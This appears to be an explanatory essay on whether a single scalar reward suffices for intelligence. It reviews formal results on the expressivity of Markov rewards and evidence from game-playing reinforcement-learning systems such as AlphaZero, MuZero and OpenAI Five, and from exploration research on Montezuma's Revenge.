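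Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. If a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those returns. Except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest return, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit.

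### Several drives in one animal

Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology, where natural selection has one objective, reproduction, but has produced animals with many. Even an appetite for salt involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration. Dopamine mostly signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, and it drives learning in several distinct systems, so it is a weaker candidate for the brain's single reward than it looks. A region at the front of the brain may value different goods on a common scale. If so, their relative values keep changing. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal.

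A scalar reward can allow the relative importance of drives to change, because the state can include conditions such as hunger. A meal might bring a reward of 5 to a hungry animal and 0 to a full one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is otherwise critical of scalar reward, concedes that a fixed function can merge several drives into one number and that the state can absorb weights that vary with context. It also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry prediction errors about different features of a reward, and experiments in which agents built from several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one reward. These findings are good evidence that several signals help an agent learn, but they don't show that a single number couldn't define the goal.

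*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that the real difficulty lies in drives that set a minimum to meet rather than an amount to maximise. Whether a scalar reward can express such a drive depends on what the minimum applies to. A reward of 1 for each day on which the animal meets all its minimums, and 0 otherwise, expresses the goal of meeting them as often as possible. A requirement to survive with a probability of at least 95%, and to seek mates only once that is met, applies to probabilities rather than single outcomes, so it has the same problem as the coin toss.

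Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is too strong, since a single reward can penalize pain heavily at once and let the penalty for hunger grow slowly. But the argument has some merit if the animal discounts the two at different rates. If pain loses half its weight with each hour of delay and hunger only 1%, then a pain ten hours away counts for 0.1% of its full weight and a hunger pang for 90%. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Pitis and colleagues that the best policy for a sum of rewards discounted at different rates can depend on how much time has passed, which a Markov reward cannot always reproduce unless the designer adds a clock to the state.

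### Strict priorities

A single number can represent any lexicographic goal over a finite set of outcomes, although Vamplew and colleagues give such goals as a clear case that no scalar can represent. A lexicographic goal ranks outcomes by one objective and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Suppose a delivery robot must above all avoid accidents, and should otherwise make as many deliveries as it can, up to 99 a day. A reward of 1 per delivery and −100 per accident ranks every possible day correctly, because even 99 extra deliveries cannot make up for one accident. More generally, a designer can number the outcomes in any finite set from worst to best and use those numbers as rewards.

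A single score cannot express a strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously. Suppose harm and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1, and less harm always comes first and speed only breaks ties. At each level of harm, a scoring function must give the fastest outcome a higher score than the slowest, so the scores for that level span an interval. The intervals for different levels cannot overlap, because less harm must always score higher. Each interval contains a fraction, so every level of harm would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

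When accidents are a matter of chance, the delivery robot runs into the same problem as in the continuous case. With a penalty of 100 points per accident, an extra 0.5% risk of an accident lowers the expected reward by only 0.5 points, so the robot will accept that risk for one more delivery. A strict priority on avoiding accidents would forbid any extra risk. Raising the penalty to 10,000 reduces the maximum risk the robot will accept per delivery from 1% to 0.01%, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward ranks all policies in lexicographic order unless one objective makes the other irrelevant.

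Ranking all policies is a demanding standard. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the lexicographically best policy optimal. To set that penalty, the designer needs to know the smallest difference in risk that the robot's decisions can make.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked more generally what a designer can convey through reward. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, two of the authors of "Reward is enough", took part in this work. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can influence him only by choosing a Markov reward. The task may take one of three forms:

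- a set of acceptable policies, each of which should be optimal while every other policy earns less;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some of them unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through.

For each form, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Gloves can illustrate their basic case, which has two states and two actions. Bob puts on a left glove and then a right one, each red or blue, and Alice wants them to match. The reward for the right glove cannot depend on the colour of the left, so Alice can set only four rewards, one for each colour of each glove. The two matching pairs together use each reward once, and so do the two mismatched pairs. The two totals are therefore equal, so the matching pairs cannot both earn more than the mismatched ones.

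In another of their examples, Abel and colleagues put Bob on a grid with an obstacle in the middle and ask him to walk all the way round it, in either direction. Call the directions left and right, and suppose that "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from every cell. Let V(s) be the highest return available from cell s. Going left from s and continuing left achieves V(s), and so does going right and continuing right, so

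V(s) = r(s, left) + γV(s₁) = r(s, right) + γV(s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the cells to the left and right. Neither move ever costs Bob anything, in any cell. Now take any policy that goes left in some cells and right in others. After n steps, the discounted rewards it has collected plus γⁿ times the highest return from its current cell still add up to V(s). As n grows, the second part shrinks to nothing, so the policy has earned V(s) and is optimal too. One such policy goes right in one cell and left in the next, and shuttles between the two forever.

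The proof requires both policies to be optimal from every cell. On the loop, policies that are optimal from the starting cell meet this requirement, because each one passes through every cell. This reasoning fails in a straight corridor. If Bob starts in the middle and there is a reward at each end, he does best to keep going whichever way he set out, so an ordinary Markov reward can express the task.

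Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, reward could express only some of these sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The share was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones, not also tie with each other. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no reward that works in both, so whoever designs the reward may need to know in advance which environment the agent will be in.

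One way around this limit is to use several rewards at once. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that a vector of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which supports Vamplew and colleagues. Another way is to include information about the past in the state. If Bob's state records his last move, Alice can reward him for repeating it, and if it records the colour of the left glove, she can reward him for a match. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards because they are standard in the field and because the number of possible histories grows too fast for an agent to learn a separate reward for each.

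### When does the reward hypothesis hold?

Bowling and colleagues replaced the search for counterexamples with an exact condition. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with certain probabilities. They then prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

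1. **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the goal either prefers one or is indifferent. A person who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare lacks such a preference, which differs from valuing them equally.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is better than a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This must hold however the coins are weighted, provided both have the same weight.
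4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms with which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory in economics. They guarantee a function u that gives each history a number, such that the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected u. These four axioms already suffice if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the designer can pay the agent the increase in u at each step. The running payment for food and water worked in this way. The fifth axiom lets the designer dispense with the history, by ensuring that

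u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it. This is the familiar discounted return.

Each of the earlier difficulties violates a particular axiom. The glove example violates the fifth, under which a first step may weaken the preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it, since γ(t) is never negative. A red right glove is better after a red left glove but worse after a blue one. The minimum of average food and water violates independence. A and B are equally bad, so a coin toss between them should be just as bad, but the toss is better under this goal. Strict priorities violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity.

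Intransitive preferences arise in ordinary RLHF, where the reward comes from many people's comparisons. Suppose three raters rank the answers X, Y and Z from best to worst, the first as X, Y, Z, the second as Y, Z, X, and the third as Z, X, Y. Two out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No scalar reward r can reproduce all three majorities, because the differences r(X) − r(Y), r(Y) − r(Z) and r(Z) − r(X) always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a finer representation of the answers can expose a conflict that no scalar reward can fit. The cycle may not appear in a coarser reward model, because it may treat different answers as the same.

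The result leaves open whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. Psychologists have found that human choices violate them in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal differs from the behaviour of a person pursuing it, so an erratic person may still have a consistent goal. That is possible, but it makes the reward hypothesis a claim about the goals people would state on reflection, and some people would still give safety strict priority after reflecting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such lexicographic goals, in the tradition of a 1953 extension of utility theory that dropped continuity.

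### Risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine two further kinds of goal. One involves caution about risk. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The guaranteed 5 then has a value of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the same person already has 100 points, the gamble is slightly better, with an average value of 10.27 against √105 = 10.25 for the guaranteed option. The right choice depends on past winnings, which a Markov reward does not include.

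Their theorem applies to discount factors of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases. It shows that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's. A designer who knows the environment can sometimes avoid the problem, because many of these trajectories never occur there, but the resulting reward may fail in other environments. Silver and colleagues' statement that rewards can represent risk-averse goals is still correct in their framework, where the environment, and therefore the reward, can depend on the entire history.

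The other kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, such as the instruction to always be able to return to the start. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but in one of them the storeroom door locks behind the robot. Entering the storeroom violates the instruction only in that building, but a reward that depends only on the room and the action must treat both cases alike. A suitable reward exists for each building separately, but to write it, someone must work out which rooms have a way back. Skalse and Abate think this goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue a task in places the designer doesn't know.

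They also acknowledge that requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is a strict standard. If the task is to follow a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer the stricter standard because a real agent rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank better imperfect policies above worse ones.

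### Does the 2021 claim need every goal to be a reward?

Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. Theirs requires only that some reward produce the abilities of intelligence, so a goal that no reward can express is not a counterexample. If anything, a reward that depends on the past helps their case because it requires memory. An animal whose reward is min(food, water), for example, has to remember how much it has eaten and drunk.

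To refute the 2021 claim, Vamplew and colleagues would have to name an ability that a scalar reward cannot produce. They accept that it can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language. They doubt that it can produce the full range of human language, because a speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing the listener's trust. But an agent with a single long-term reward also has reason to keep that trust, because it will need the same listener again. Their argument about generalisation is stronger. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on a fixed mixture of time, comfort, safety and fuel use must learn again, whereas one that has learned about each separately can switch policies at once. However, a car with a scalar reward can observe its fuel use and the price of fuel, and can learn to predict both. The example therefore shows that a vector reward makes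 adaptation easier, but not that adaptation requires one.

Vamplew and colleagues also grant that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal rewards, as animals did under natural selection. They think it is more practical to design the internal rewards in, but acknowledge that this does not count against the hypothesis. They also argue that several objectives would make a powerful agent safer, which is a separate question from whether one objective could make it intelligent.

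The formal results do undermine another of Silver and colleagues' claims, that maximising cumulative reward is the general problem and that multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning are special cases of it. A goal that violates independence or continuity is not a special case of maximising an expected scalar. Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward is the special case, since a single reward is a vector of length one. However, a vector reward needs an additional rule for choosing between policies, and if that rule satisfies the first four axioms, it is equivalent to ranking policies by a single number. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that expressiveness is only one reason to choose a way of stating goals. Markov rewards became standard largely because they suit efficient algorithms for planning and learning.

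The results also weaken the inference from McCarthy and Sutton that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, because it assumes that every goal can be expressed as a reward. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Theorems about ranking policies cannot answer that question.

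## How far do the game-playing successes support the hypothesis?

Games let researchers see which abilities an agent acquires from reward, and *Reward is enough* relies mainly on Go. Researchers had long studied the game's openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero had one objective, to win, and received a reward only for the final result. Silver and colleagues argue that this produced a deeper understanding of each part of the game, and abilities that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing influence over the board against secure territory. They add that AlphaZero learned these abilities as an integrated whole, and that the same method produced different abilities in chess. Their other examples are agents that play Atari video games and robots that learned to separate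 objects and adjust their grip when rewarded only for successful grips. They acknowledge that all these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

### Six systems and what they started with

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. The researchers used the same settings for every game but trained a new network for each, on about 38 days of play. On 29 of the games, the agent scored more than 75% as well as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. The agent had a short horizon. It made 15 decisions a second and discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision,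 so a reward a minute away counted for about 0.01% as much as an immediate one.

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the earlier version 100–0. The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught network played better within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features. In Go, then, human data gave programs a faster start but no lasting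 advantage.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), calling the result AlphaZero. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It needed 44 million games of practice, about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for sixty years.

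AlphaZero used the rules of each game to look ahead. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), had to learn a model to do so. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human tester's. A variant that learned more from each game reached seven times the human score with roughly the same 38 days of play as the 2015 agent.

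The last two systems played long video games in which much of the map is hidden. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). According to DeepMind (2019), its agents first learned from examples of human play, then improved by playing against one another in a league where they kept adapting. Since AlphaStar learned from both human examples and reward, its rank can't show what reward alone would have achieved.

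OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted it to maximise its chance of winning, but a match involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess. They therefore used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources, and they report that these rewards were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which characters bought items. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

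All six systems practised in a working copy of the game. The second column of the table shows whether each system could also use the rules to plan.

| System | Rules supplied for planning? | Human games used? | Reward | Play in training | Games per trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agent | No | No | Changes in score, cut to +1 or −1 | About 38 days per game | One |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No | Final result only | 4.9 million games, or 29 million for the larger version | One |
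| AlphaZero | Yes | No | Final result only | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | One |
| MuZero | Only the legal moves in the current position | No | Final result in board games, score in Atari | Up to 20 billion frames per Atari game, or about 10.5 years | One |
| AlphaStar | No | Yes | Win or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies | League matches, after imitation of human play | One |
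| OpenAI Five | No | No | Shaped by hand | 180 days of training, or more than 16,000 years of play at the typical rate | One, with 17 of its 117 characters |

### From a final result to intermediate skills

A chess program that hears only "won" or "lost" after 80 moves still has to learn that an exposed king is dangerous. AlphaZero does so by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result between −1 and +1.
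2. A search tries out continuations, guided by those estimates, and arrives at improved move probabilities π.
3. The program plays a move according to π and continues in this way, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z, and p closer to π, in the positions from that game.

The last step minimises

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

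where the final term keeps the network's weights θ small. The first term turns the result into a judgement of every position along the way. Suppose that players who reach a certain kind of position go on to win 70% of the time, draw 10% and lose 20%. The value with the smallest average squared error is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If players with exposed kings lose more often than others, the network learns a lower value for such positions. The search will then avoid them, long before any checkmate is in sight. In this way the program learns to keep its king safe without ever receiving a reward for it.

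The second term teaches the network to choose in advance what the search would have chosen after some thought. At each point, the search follows the move with the highest total of Q, the average value found after that move so far, and a bonus

U = k·P·√N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, N the number of simulations so far, n the number that tried this move, and k a constant. The bonus favours moves that the network likes and moves that the search has neglected. Take a position with two moves, and let k = 1. The network gives 90% to a quiet move and 10% to a sacrifice, but the search finds that the quiet move leads to even positions (Q = 0) and the sacrifice to good ones (Q = 0.5). Of 800 simulations, about 50 will go to the quiet move and 750 to the sacrifice. The network's target for the sacrifice is therefore 94% instead of 10%. Next time it will suggest the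 sacrifice immediately, and the search can spend its effort on what comes after.

The skills build on one another. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed influence, territory and the basics of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. It learned some skills in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

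AlphaZero's only reward is the final result of each game, but much of the information it learns from comes from search. At 800 simulations a move, an 80-move game of chess involves about 64,000 simulations for a single result. Search also accounts for much of the finished program's strength. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time). People wrote the search procedure, which in AlphaZero depends on perfect knowledge of the rules.

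MuZero removes most of this dependence. One network turns what the program observes into an internal state, and a second predicts how each imagined action would change that state. Training requires the internal states to predict the reward, the value and the move that the search would choose over the next five steps. They don't have to represent the board, and nobody tells the program how pieces move. In Go the learned model worked as well as the real rules, even in searches about 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

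This is some of the best experimental support for the argument from demand, because the model's content came only from what the agent needed to predict to score well. However, the designers decided that the agent would have a model and use it to search.

### Human concepts and new ones

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, although a program could win at chess without any human-like understanding. The evidence comes from probes, simple models that predict a human concept from the activity inside the network. If a probe succeeds, the network contains the information in an accessible form. The paper also traces when each concept appeared in training and in which part of the network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, analysed how AlphaZero's opening play developed.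 AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so the concepts that probes detect in its network must have come from the rules, the reward and self-play. This is good evidence that an agent can acquire recognisable abilities without being directly rewarded for them. It is weaker evidence that the agent needed those abilities to win, because a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use to choose moves.

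*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. It first found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. It then extracted concepts from the network and kept those that another AI agent could learn and that human games did not contain. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions in which AlphaZero applied these concepts, and afterwards did better on further positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to estimate how much others would gain. But the result supports Silver and colleagues' view that imitation alone is limiting, because reward led to knowledge that was missing from the human record and that experts could use.

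### Tool use in hide-and-seek

Unlike board games, the simulated world in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents objects to move and build with. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Their objective was to hide or to find, and they learned by standard RL methods. Play went through six phases, in each of which one team's new strategy forced the other to adapt. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

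*Reward is enough* counts other agents as part of the environment. By that definition, the environment kept getting richer although the objects in it stayed the same. A shelter is of little use against a seeker that wanders at random, and a ramp is of little use until somebody builds a wall. Competition can therefore create challenges that a designer would otherwise have to plan. The same thing happens in AlphaZero's self-play, where the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. However, the designers had provided objects that made good tools, and discovering what a ramp is for is easier than inventing one.

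### A learning rule that came from reward

In all the systems so far, people wrote the rule by which the agent learns. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), co-written by David Silver and Satinder Singh, describes how a computer found the rule as well. The rule, called DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. It starts out random and therefore useless. A large population of agents learns by it, each in its own environment, and the system measures how well they do. The system then calculates how to adjust the rule so that the agents would have done better, and repeats the process.

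The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and the rule determines what they come to represent. After training, these predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agent's future choices would be. Their meaning came from the search for higher reward, though a human designer might well have chosen to predict the rewards too.

Oh and colleagues developed the first version of their learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, better than earlier human-designed rules. This measure averages the middle half of the scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. Because the rule was developed on the same games, its performance elsewhere is more informative. It did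 well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, neither of which was used to develop it. A second version, Disco103, was developed on a larger and more varied set of environments and performed even better.

DiscoRL supports the conjecture more than the hypothesis. One obstacle to the conjecture is that people have to invent better learning methods. Some of that work can evidently be automated, and more varied environments give better results. But only the learning rule carries over to a new game. Each new game still needs a new agent, which starts without any skill.

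The six systems in the table date from 2015 to 2019. Programs have long been better than people at chess, shogi and Go, although specially trained opponents have found ways to beat strong Go programs. Recent research such as DiscoRL focuses more on methods that work across many games than on beating people at another one. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but what a network learned about one did not carry over to another. Plaat (2020) points out in the textbook *Learning to Play* that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

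### Which parts of the hypothesis do games support?

Chess, shogi and Go show that a reward for the final result can be enough when a system has the rules, or a learned substitute for them, and plays tens of millions of games. The two long video games needed more help. OpenAI Five's shaped reward is still a single number, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis. But to shape it, the designers had to know which intermediate achievements lead to a win, and a reward for winning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Two systems can't establish that longer games always need such help, and Berner and colleagues believe that OpenAI Five could eventually have played better without its scripts. Still, the natural world is more like Dota 2 than chess in how long its tasks are and how much is hidden.

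Within each game, the successes strongly support the claim that a single reward can produce many abilities. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics, endgames and long-term judgement from one reward, and the hide-and-seek agents learned to build and to use tools. These abilities are all for playing a particular game, though, and none of the agents acquired language or a general ability to pursue new goals. Silver and colleagues would expect this, since Go requires neither, but it means their step from Go to the natural world is an extrapolation.

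Chess also shows that different mixes of abilities can earn high reward in the same environment. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, and both played far better than any person. A program can make up for less accurate evaluation of positions by searching more of them, so high reward did not require AlphaZero's particular mix of evaluation and search.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero was about 600 Elo points stronger with a single network for choosing moves and judging positions than with two separate networks, though it was slightly worse at predicting expert moves. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation but mainly to the shared representation, which has to serve both tasks. This is direct evidence that integrated abilities can be worth more than separate ones. However, the reward did not produce the integration by itself, because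 people chose to use one network. OpenAI Five also shows that an agent can beat world champions at Dota 2 when it has learned to fight but buys items by script.

Games provide the least support for the claim that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. AlphaZero played different games but received the same kind of reward in each, so its results don't test this claim. The hide-and-seek experiment did compare rewards, and its results were unfavourable to the claim. Baker and colleagues found that competition led to skills much more relevant to people than intrinsic motivation did, where agents are rewarded for exploring. However, the agents without competition also had less demanding opponents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

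A better test would be to train several copies of AlphaZero on chess with different rewards, for instance one for winning, one for capturing pieces and one for making the game last. Researchers could then use McGrath and colleagues' probes to see whether all the copies had learned about king safety and mobility. If Silver and colleagues are right about robustness, most of the concepts should appear in every copy. But chess may be too simple for a negative result to be strong evidence against them.

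The designers of these systems gave them more than a reward signal. AlphaZero started with the rules, a search procedure, a network whose layout matched the board and a list of every possible type of move. Mnih and colleagues chose the Atari agent's settings by trying them on five of the games, and told the agent when it lost a life. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 facts about the game as data at each step, so it never had to learn to see the screen. Most importantly, every system trained in a game that its designers could restart at will and run in many copies, and that computed the score or result itself. A squirrel or a robot in a real kitchen has none of these advantages.

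## What do the game-playing failures count against?

An agent may fail at a game because of its learning algorithm, and a different algorithm may succeed. If every practical way of learning from reward keeps failing, that counts against the conjecture that powerful RL agents will become generally intelligent. Only agents that score well without the abilities their game seems to require could count against the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

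### Montezuma's Revenge and the first reward

The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where their human tester scored 4,367. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The first reward is 100 points for collecting a key. To reach the key, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull, climb another ladder and jump once more. The explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

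The agent explored by sometimes pressing a random button. Before the first reward, its value estimates gave it no reason to prefer one action to another, so finding that reward depended on luck. If a reward requires n correct decisions in a row, and a random choice is correct with probability p each time, an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. If reaching the key took only ten decisions, each with one correct action out of the joystick's 18, a random player would succeed on average once in 18¹⁰ (about 3.6 trillion) attempts, which would take about 75,000 years at 15 decisions a second.

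Real games are more forgiving. If three of the 18 actions would work at each decision, the average falls to 6¹⁰ attempts, about 60 million, and the wait to 15 months. But with twenty such decisions, the wait rises to about 150 million years. An extra reward halfway through the ten decisions would cut the wait to about an hour and a half, provided the agent learned the first half before attempting the second. This is why OpenAI Five's hand-made rewards helped so much. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent with a long stream of experience cannot learn without intermediate feedback. Montezuma's Revenge provides some, but too rarely for random exploration to find it.

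Exploration bonuses add a second reward for novelty. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues used a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a screen. The bonus for a screen seen 100 times is a tenth of the bonus for a screen seen once. Because screens rarely repeat exactly, the researchers estimated N from a model that predicts how familiar an image is. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, their agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while an agent without the bonus had visited two.

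*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured novelty differently, using two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The second network's errors are large on unfamiliar screens, so they serve as the bonus. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, more than a typical human player. Agents that seek out whatever they can't predict may get stuck watching a screen of random noise, and this design also avoids that problem.

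These bonuses were less general than they first appeared. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them across the Atari games with the same underlying agent. Researchers had tuned the bonuses to Montezuma's Revenge, a famous failure, and they helped on that game, but overall they did no better than occasional random actions.

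*Agent57* (2020), by Badia, Piot and colleagues, describes the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The agent, also called Agent57, averaged about 9,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. It learned a family of policies that gave different weights to novelty and to distant rewards, and a separate component learned which of them to use at each stage of training. Part of its novelty bonus reset each time a game began, so it was still rewarded for revisiting rooms that led to new ones. The extra help it got was mostly more experience. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), by Kapturowski and colleagues, reports that Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames per game, or about 42 years of play, to pass the benchmark on every game. The paper's own agent needed 390 million, or about 75 days.

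Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) keeps an archive of places it has reached, picks one, returns to it and explores from there. In the ten-decision example, a player that can always resume from the furthest point it has reached needs about six tries per decision, or 60 altogether, instead of 60 million. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points. When the researchers also programmed it to recognise the explorer's position, the room and the keys, the average rose above 650,000, and its best run beat the human world record.

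But Go-Explore returned to a place by loading a saved state of the game, and a robot that has dropped a plate can't do that. It then had to practise its best routes until it could follow them despite random disturbances. A later version learned to return by playing, so it didn't need saved states.

The failure at Montezuma's Revenge therefore counts against a way of exploring, not against the hypothesis. Within five years, other agents had solved the problem without human demonstrations, but their designers had to add a reward for novelty that the game doesn't provide. Silver and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, accepting that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves. The defence is consistent, but it means the game's own reward was not enough for these agents to learn from.

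### How much experience is too much?

The stronger objection from Atari is poor sample efficiency. Agent57 practised each game for the equivalent of decades, compared with about two hours for the human tester. An agent that needs decades of practice for every new skill can learn only in a simulator.

Part of the gap comes from what people already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game with ladders, spikes and a key, then redrew it to make the objects unrecognizable. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the version that hid all the familiar clues. An RL agent took about the same time on both, because it had no prior knowledge of what ladders are for. Comparing an untrained network with an adult therefore exaggerates the weakness of learning from reward, although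 the agent was still much slower than people playing without the clues.

Better algorithms closed much of the remaining gap. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, exceeded the human tester's median score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It learned more from each frame by building a world model and planning with it. The set leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, so the result shows only that learning can be fast where rewards are frequent. The amount of experience needed on Atari has varied more than a thousandfold with the algorithm and the game, so how much one agent needs is weak evidence of how much another will need.

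### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

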